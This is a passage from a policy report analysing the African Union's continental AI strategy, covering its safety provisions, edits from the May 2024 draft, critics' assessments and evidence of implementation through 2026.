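The centre of excellence sounds most like the AI safety institutes that several governments have founded since 2023, but it would probably do different work. Many of those institutes test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. Segun and colleagues point out that African groups lack the computing power for complex automated tests of this kind. The AU's description of the centre closely follows its list of digital, political and physical threats, and mentions analysis but not testing.

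Red-teaming and long-term research have the widest scope. Testers could find that a system behaves in ways its developers did not intend, and researchers could choose to study loss of control. The AU does not ask for this work, but the strategy does not rule it out.

### Changes from the May draft

In the safety chapter of its May draft, the African Union recommended effective regulation of AI surveillance, particularly where surveillance compromises the work of groups defending others' rights. The Commission dropped this recommendation. The final text still mentions illegal surveillance as a threat but makes no specific proposal to regulate it.

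This was a significant loss, because African governments use the technology themselves. Ugandan police said that facial recognition cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, while activists feared misuse by a government with a poor human rights record, according to Segun and colleagues. Activists in Zimbabwe had similar fears about cameras in Bulawayo. The public registers could reveal such systems, but only if they covered the police.

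The Commission replaced the surveillance recommendation with one on child online safety. It recommended updating child protection rules to take account of AI and giving AI training to the police and regulators who enforce them. It also added a call for a legal framework to regulate digital platforms. One of the risks to African values in the May text was that AI developed abroad threatened "democratic sovereignty". In July, the Commission changed this to "national sovereignty". Together, these edits put more weight on threats from criminals, platforms and foreign technology, and less on what governments might do to their own citizens. The Commission did not explain any of the edits, so they may not reflect a single decision.

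The final text also omits a proposed knowledge base on AI safety, which would have helped member states share information about reducing risks. It leaves that task largely to the annual conference.

The African Alliance on AI, which was later abandoned, was originally meant to represent Africa on existential risk. The May draft gave it a leading role in global "debates and decision-making" on the subject. The final text instead gives the Commission a leading role in the debates and omits decision-making.

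### Present harms and imported risks

There is a good case for concentrating on harms that Africans already face. Segun and colleagues describe how altered audio clips and social media bots spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 elections and worsened ethnic tensions. OpenAI banned the accounts of a self-described youth organisation that had used ChatGPT to try to influence a presidential election in Ghana. The researchers worry that powerful countries' growing focus on the technical side of AI safety could lead global governance to neglect social and economic harms, to which Africa is more vulnerable. Africa also has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, so rules for developers of the most advanced AI models would apply to almost nobody on the continent.

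But the same researchers argue that the risks of frontier models are universal, even if some countries will suffer more than others. African countries depend on foreign AI, so they import its faults along with its benefits. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) makes a similar argument about countries that mostly consume AI, describing AI as "arriving regardless" through foreign investment and the rapid spread of general-purpose tools.

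Iluobe and Selvan distinguish "proximate" risks, such as disinformation and bias, from "structural" ones, such as concentrated power, weakened democracy and AI systems with goals that conflict with human welfare. They read AI strategies from 13 African countries and the AU, along with 35 speeches and other public statements, and found that governments overwhelmingly discuss proximate risks. In their judgement, the AU strategy's attention to safety is medium-high, above that of seven of the 13 countries. The strategy also addresses structural risks more than their general conclusion implies. It discusses foreign influence, threats to democracy and Africa's need for its own AI capabilities, but not AI with harmful goals.

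One defence of this gap is that poor countries must deal with electricity, health and schools first. Iluobe and Selvan see some merit in this, but reply that some of the risks are already present, since dependence on foreign technology is building up now and will be hard to reverse. They add that large technology companies influence which problems governments treat as urgent. Iluobe and Selvan also concede that no national government can manage structural risks alone. This supports the AU's decision to take existential risk to international forums, though a single recommendation gives its diplomats little to argue for.

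The AU's narrow definition of safety is a problem even for those who care only about present harms. Many AI tools in Africa run on models trained mainly on European and American data, and Segun and colleagues question how accurate they are for African users. They add that power cuts could interrupt diagnostic tools when patients need them. An AI system can injure someone without any attack or data breach. African governments cannot redesign a foreign model, but they can refuse to buy one that has not passed tests on local patients. The AU recommends standards for public purchasing and suggests that governments look at how they approve medical AI, but neither proposal includes a test of reliability.

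## How have commentators judged the strategy, and what has been carried out?

Many commentators welcomed the AU's decision to write a continental AI strategy. Critics argue that the Commission wrote it too quickly, borrowed too much from Europe and left the work to governments that often lack the means to do it. By the end of the strategy's first phase in December 2026, more African countries had national AI strategies, but it was much less clear how many of the proposed continental bodies existed.

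### Early reactions

According to *Beyond the good and bad*, a summary by the Ugandan civil society group Pollicy, people in policymaking, data science and development gave the strategy "considerable applause". They thought it was well timed because it let Africa join the global discussion of AI while planning for both benefits and harms. Akana and King'ori expected it to be a "guiding light" for countries writing national rules.

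In *Africa's New AI Strategy* (2024), the Global Center on AI Governance praises the strategy's "distinctly rights-driven, inclusive approach", but also mentions gaps in international partnerships and data governance. The centre was partly judging its own work, because its chief executive, Rachel Adams, and a researcher, Ayantola Alayande, had taken a large part in the drafting and consultation.

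### Purpose and process

Yilma and Wodajo make the broadest criticism, arguing that the strategy was produced in a rushed and opaque process between April and July 2024, mainly for use in UN negotiations.

Yilma and Wodajo start from the premise that a strategy is normally a long-term plan that governments later carry out through laws and institutions, as the EU did. The European Commission set out its AI strategy in 2018 and hinted at legislation, which became the AI Act in 2024. Yilma and Wodajo find no clear path to legislation in the AU's text, whether through a treaty or non-binding continental rules. They conclude that the AU did not mean the strategy to be a permanent policy document. They warn that without stronger arrangements to follow it, African policymakers would be "settling for less" than other regions.

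The criticism that the strategy was rushed applies more to its writing and consultation than to the idea, which African officials had discussed since 2019. AUDA-NEPAD's February 2024 draft roadmap already advised governments to write national AI strategies, share data centres and train workers in widely spoken African languages.

At least one person, Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, may have worked on both the AU strategy and AUDA-NEPAD's draft. Yilma calls Ndiaye one of the strategy's drafters in a separate article on African AI ethics, and AUDA-NEPAD's draft lists Ndiaye among its researchers. Even with this earlier work to draw on, three months was very little time to consult the public and agree a text for 55 countries.

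The charge of opacity has better support. On 22 July 2024, Kristophina Shilongo and two civil society groups, Pollicy and the Media Institute of Southern Africa, sent the AU an open letter signed by nearly 45 organisations and individuals. They asked for full participation at a coming summit where they expected heads of state to adopt the strategy, but the Executive Council had already endorsed it on 19 July. Several people asked the letter's organisers for a copy of the adopted text, which the AU did not put on its website until August.

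In a later essay, Shilongo and the two groups reported that the AU had not replied. They also pointed out that short consultations were common at the AU. In 2021 it gave the public almost as little time to discuss its Data Policy Framework, although it did share a framework for people to comment on. The UN timetable may therefore not be the only reason for the rush in 2024. The 2024 process was not completely closed, since KICTANet posted the AU's May draft online.

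CIPIT, the technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, is less critical of the consultation. Its paper *An In-Depth Analysis of the AU-AI Continental Strategy* accepts that the drafters involved experts from across the continent, but finds that they gave too little attention to the most vulnerable users of AI. It recommends giving people with disabilities, women and rural Africans a way to report how the strategy is working for them.

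CIPIT also thinks the AU has published too many documents. Governments now have a white paper, a roadmap and a strategy, and may each take different priorities from these or turn to the EU's rules instead. Cambridge researchers found a similar problem across 99 AU documents. Most were general digital policies or communiqués, and Bennett School (2025) describes "overlapping drafts" and fragmented coordination. But the researchers admired the AU's ambition in treating its lack of capacity as a reason to act.

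Yilma and Wodajo's claim about the strategy's purpose is harder to defend. They treat the passages on domestication and new continental boards as signs of incoherence, but the AU may have wanted a text to serve as both a diplomatic position and a guide for governments. The AU also planned to offer model laws, which suggests that it expected legislation to follow.

The AU's later conduct also suggests that the strategy was more than a negotiating paper. In April 2025, seven months after UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, the Commission's new chairperson, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, was still presenting the strategy as the basis for helping governments, according to the African Union (2025).

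Others see diplomacy as one of the strategy's better uses. Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, treats the strategy as an example of how African states can coordinate their positions before international talks reach their final stages. The article was written after the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. It responds to a well-known account by the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who identifies three centres of digital power: the United States, China and the EU. Spiniello objects that this account presents other countries mainly as recipients of foreign rules, platforms and equipment. Spiniello asks how the AU can gain influence while others control the infrastructure and the agenda, but does not try to show that it has become a fourth power.

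### Originality

Yilma and Wodajo also doubt that the strategy expresses an African vision. They think much of it follows concepts from Western intergovernmental organisations, citing the drafters' dialogue with the OECD in March 2024. A published account of the event welcomed the "timely sharing of information and best practices" to inform the strategy. The dialogue gave the OECD a chance to influence the strategy, but the account does not show that the drafters used anything they heard. The strategy's list of AI threats is firmer evidence of borrowing, because much of its wording matches a British government paper.

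The two scholars also worry that the AU encourages states to look abroad for models by naming EU, Canadian and British rules as good practice. Many African states did this with data protection and cybercrime, passing laws inspired by European ones while leaving the AU's own Malabo Convention unratified.

New AI bills in Kenya and Ethiopia support this prediction. Yilma and Grace Mutung'u explain in allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026) that both bills follow the EU in regulating systems according to risk. They object that this approach suits countries with well-funded regulators and consumers who know their rights, though they do not think it is bad in itself. It is unclear whether the AU's text influenced the two bills, since the EU's law would have been an obvious model without it.

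In *Decolonizing the governance of artificial intelligence in Africa* (2026), the legal scholar Jake Effoduh argues that the AU strategy and national initiatives in Morocco and Nigeria copy foreign models with little adaptation to African legal traditions and knowledge. Effoduh calls this "normative mimicry" and argues that, together with dependence on outsiders, it limits African policymakers' choices even when they speak of digital sovereignty. Effoduh wants more public participation, more accountability to communities and a larger role for African philosophy.

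Nanjala Nyabola takes a more favourable view of the strategy in the same issue of *Science and Public Policy* (2026). Nyabola considers it a distinct approach to regulating AI because it is rooted in African ideas about what a person is, in which people exist through their relationships with others and with nature. Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy, is the best-known example. According to Yilma and Wodajo's summary, Nyabola criticises superficial uses of Ubuntu but thinks the strategy's ethical demands point in the right direction. In the article on AI ethics, Yilma questions the common assumption that Ubuntu is a pan-African system clear enough to guide AI.

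Effoduh and Nyabola disagree partly because Nyabola focuses on values and Effoduh on models of governance. The AU does give African communities, languages and priorities a central place, but for governance it relies heavily on tools that others designed, such as UNESCO's impact assessment.

Borrowed tools can still serve African values. A health ministry could use an impact assessment to examine how a diagnostic system would affect a patient's family and village as well as the patient. But the AU does not explain how to adapt its tools this way, so Effoduh's criticism is the stronger one on practical rules. Similarly, CIPIT welcomes the "Local First" principle as an attempt to bring control of AI design and regulation to Africa, but wants specific guidelines for applying it in countries with very different economies.

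Research on North Africa also suggests that governments may share the AU's aims while taking their methods from elsewhere. George Ogoh and colleagues found in *Science and Public Policy* that many national efforts there reflect the AU's hopes for ethical and inclusive growth. But Yilma and Wodajo, describing the same research, say the region's policies increasingly resemble those of Europe and North America and fit poorly with the AU's Africa-centred approach.

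### Feasibility

AU officials acknowledge the practical obstacles. In May 2025 the Commission held a policy dialogue in Addis Ababa, where its deputy chairperson, Selma Malika Haddadi, said that Africa had just 1% of the world's AI computing capacity. She called for shared regional computing centres and for data centres that run on renewable energy.

Lerato Mataboge, the commissioner for infrastructure and energy, named digital infrastructure, skills, good datasets and funding as the main problems. She said that Africa had about 3% of the world's AI specialists, and that Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt had received over 83% of the continent's AI start-up funding in the first quarter of 2025. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa's Prosperity and Collaboration*, by the AU's infrastructure programme, PIDA, reports both speeches.

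These differences matter because the AU leaves most of the work to individual states. At a UN internet forum in Oslo in June 2025, a Mauritanian official said roughly 20% of people in remote areas lacked adequate connectivity. Lacina Kone, the head of Smart Africa, said more than 1,000 African start-ups relied on foreign AI models. Digital Watch's *WS #214 AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape* (2025) summarises the discussion.

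Weak institutions may be as serious a problem as weak infrastructure. In the allAfrica article, Yilma and Mutung'u report that some countries have not set up or funded the bodies their AI strategies require. Many also have data protection laws but no regulator, or one without enough money to enforce them. The AU asks governments to begin with existing laws such as these, so poor enforcement would weaken its plan from the start.

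Foreign partners could supply money and expertise, but CIPIT warns that their support can end up defining Africa's agenda. Rwanda, for example, developed its national AI policy with Germany's development agency and the World Economic Forum, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. The policy envisages a $589 million AI ecosystem.

Some of the AU's proposals should cost much less than that. A government can publish a list of the AI systems it uses, or provide an address for complaints, without its own data centre, so a lack of computing power is a poor reason to delay these measures.

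### Declarations and meetings since 2024

The largest political commitment since the strategy's adoption is the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which governments signed at the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali in April 2025. Yilma and Wodajo report that the AU and almost all its members signed it. The declaration supports an African AI Scientific Panel of experts from the continent and the diaspora to promote research on AI's risks, opportunities and social and economic effects. Yilma and Wodajo see little new in the panel, because UN members had already agreed to create an international one with a similar role. An African panel could still study questions that a global one might neglect, such as how well AI systems work in African languages.

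At the Kigali summit, Youssouf said the AU was giving governments technical help with AI policy. The AU gives no figure for how many governments had received this help. Its only figure is for its separate Data Policy Framework, for which 22 of the 35 interested countries were receiving support. Better data rules would help governments carry out the AI strategy.

The dialogue in Addis Ababa followed a month later, as Africa Briefing's *Africa must own its AI destiny* confirms. The Commission organised it with the Ethiopian government and the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation. Participants came from more than 40 African countries. In their communiqué, they declared AI a strategic priority for the continent and promised to work together on infrastructure, datasets, computing power, skills and research. PIDA's summary of the communiqué mentions no deadlines or sums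 of money.

The organisers planned another dialogue for the AU summit in February 2026, but it is unclear whether it took place. The heads of state met that month, and the African Union chose water and sanitation as its theme for the year. Its Executive Council met on 24–25 June. It is unclear whether either meeting produced new decisions on the AI strategy.

### Progress on the first phase

The table shows the evidence for eight commitments and proposals. Where the later status is unclear, the AU may have made progress since the date given.

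| Commitment or proposal | Dated evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year implementation plan | April 2025: the African Union refers to the plan as already in use | Announced; no published plan found |
| Advisory board | July 2024: proposed in the strategy | No public evidence of its creation found |
| AI Ethics Board | July 2024: proposed in the strategy | Later status unclear |
| Expert group on peace and security | July 2024: proposed in the strategy | Later status unclear |
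| Centre of excellence on safety and security | July 2024: proposed in the strategy | Later status unclear |
| Annual safety and security conference | May 2025: general AI policy dialogue in Addis Ababa | Related event held; status of the safety conference unclear |
| AI readiness index | July 2024: proposed in the strategy | Later status unclear |
| Dedicated funding | May 2025: Mataboge names a funding gap | Later status unclear |

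The missing plan matters because the strategy itself gives no costs or numerical targets. The AU's April 2025 statement lists seven kinds of support under the plan, including help with national strategies, keeping AI specialists in Africa and attracting private investment. Without a published text, outsiders cannot tell what the AU intended to finish by the end of 2026 or how much it expected to spend.

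Several other bodies have similar names or tasks, which makes progress harder to judge. Smart Africa has an AI Council for Africa that works on computing power, datasets, algorithms, governance and markets, according to Digital Watch. *New Continental Council to Scrutinise AI's Impact on Democracy in Africa* (Whitehead, 2026) reported in October 2026 on another advisory council, which will study how AI policies affect public participation, culture and democracy. Neither group should count as the AU's advisory board unless the AU gives it that role.

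Development Diaries' *AI Is Already Deciding for Africans, But Who Is Protecting Them?* urges the Commission to bring governments, civil society and young people together before the approaching deadline "quietly passes", and calls for audits of how AI is used in practice.

### National and regional strategies

The AU counted six countries with stand-alone AI strategies in July 2024. Speakers at the Oslo forum put the number at 19 in June 2025. Mujib Jimoh gave a lower figure in the April 2026 issue of *Science and Public Policy*, finding that 17 states had taken steps towards an AI governance framework. In June 2026, Yilma and Mutung'u wrote that "over a dozen" states had adopted AI policies since Mauritius published the first in 2018.

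These figures probably differ because the researchers used different definitions and dates, not because governments abandoned their strategies. Yilma and Wodajo, for example, count a Ghanaian strategy from 2022 that is not among the AU's six. Part of the apparent growth since 2024 therefore comes from counting older documents. The number has still risen, and Kenya now has a strategy for 2025–2030 and a separate roadmap for carrying it out. Williams (2026) reports in *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans* that the Kenyan government aims to lay more than 100,000 km of optical fibre by 2027. South Africa was still at the framework stage in December 2026.

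It is difficult to tell how much of this growth the AU caused. Williams describes several states as turning the AU's guidance into national action, but Rwanda's policy dates from 2023, a year before the AU strategy. Kenya's plan covers the same years as the AU's timetable, which is consistent with AU influence but does not prove it. A government's statement that it had used the AU text would be better evidence, but it is unclear whether any government has made one.

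Gabon's government is preparing to finalise its national AI strategy after officials and development partners reviewed a draft, according to *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030* (Whitehead, 2026). At the Oslo forum, a Gambian participant worried that countries were working separately instead of agreeing on a common policy. Kone replied that national strategies need not be identical, as long as they fit together.

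Regional blocs may be better placed than the AU to make that happen, because fewer members have to agree. *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported in November that the Community's ministers have a draft regional AI strategy before them. A shared approach could make it easier for a Kenyan start-up to sell the same health or farming tool in Uganda, provided the two governments also align their national rules.
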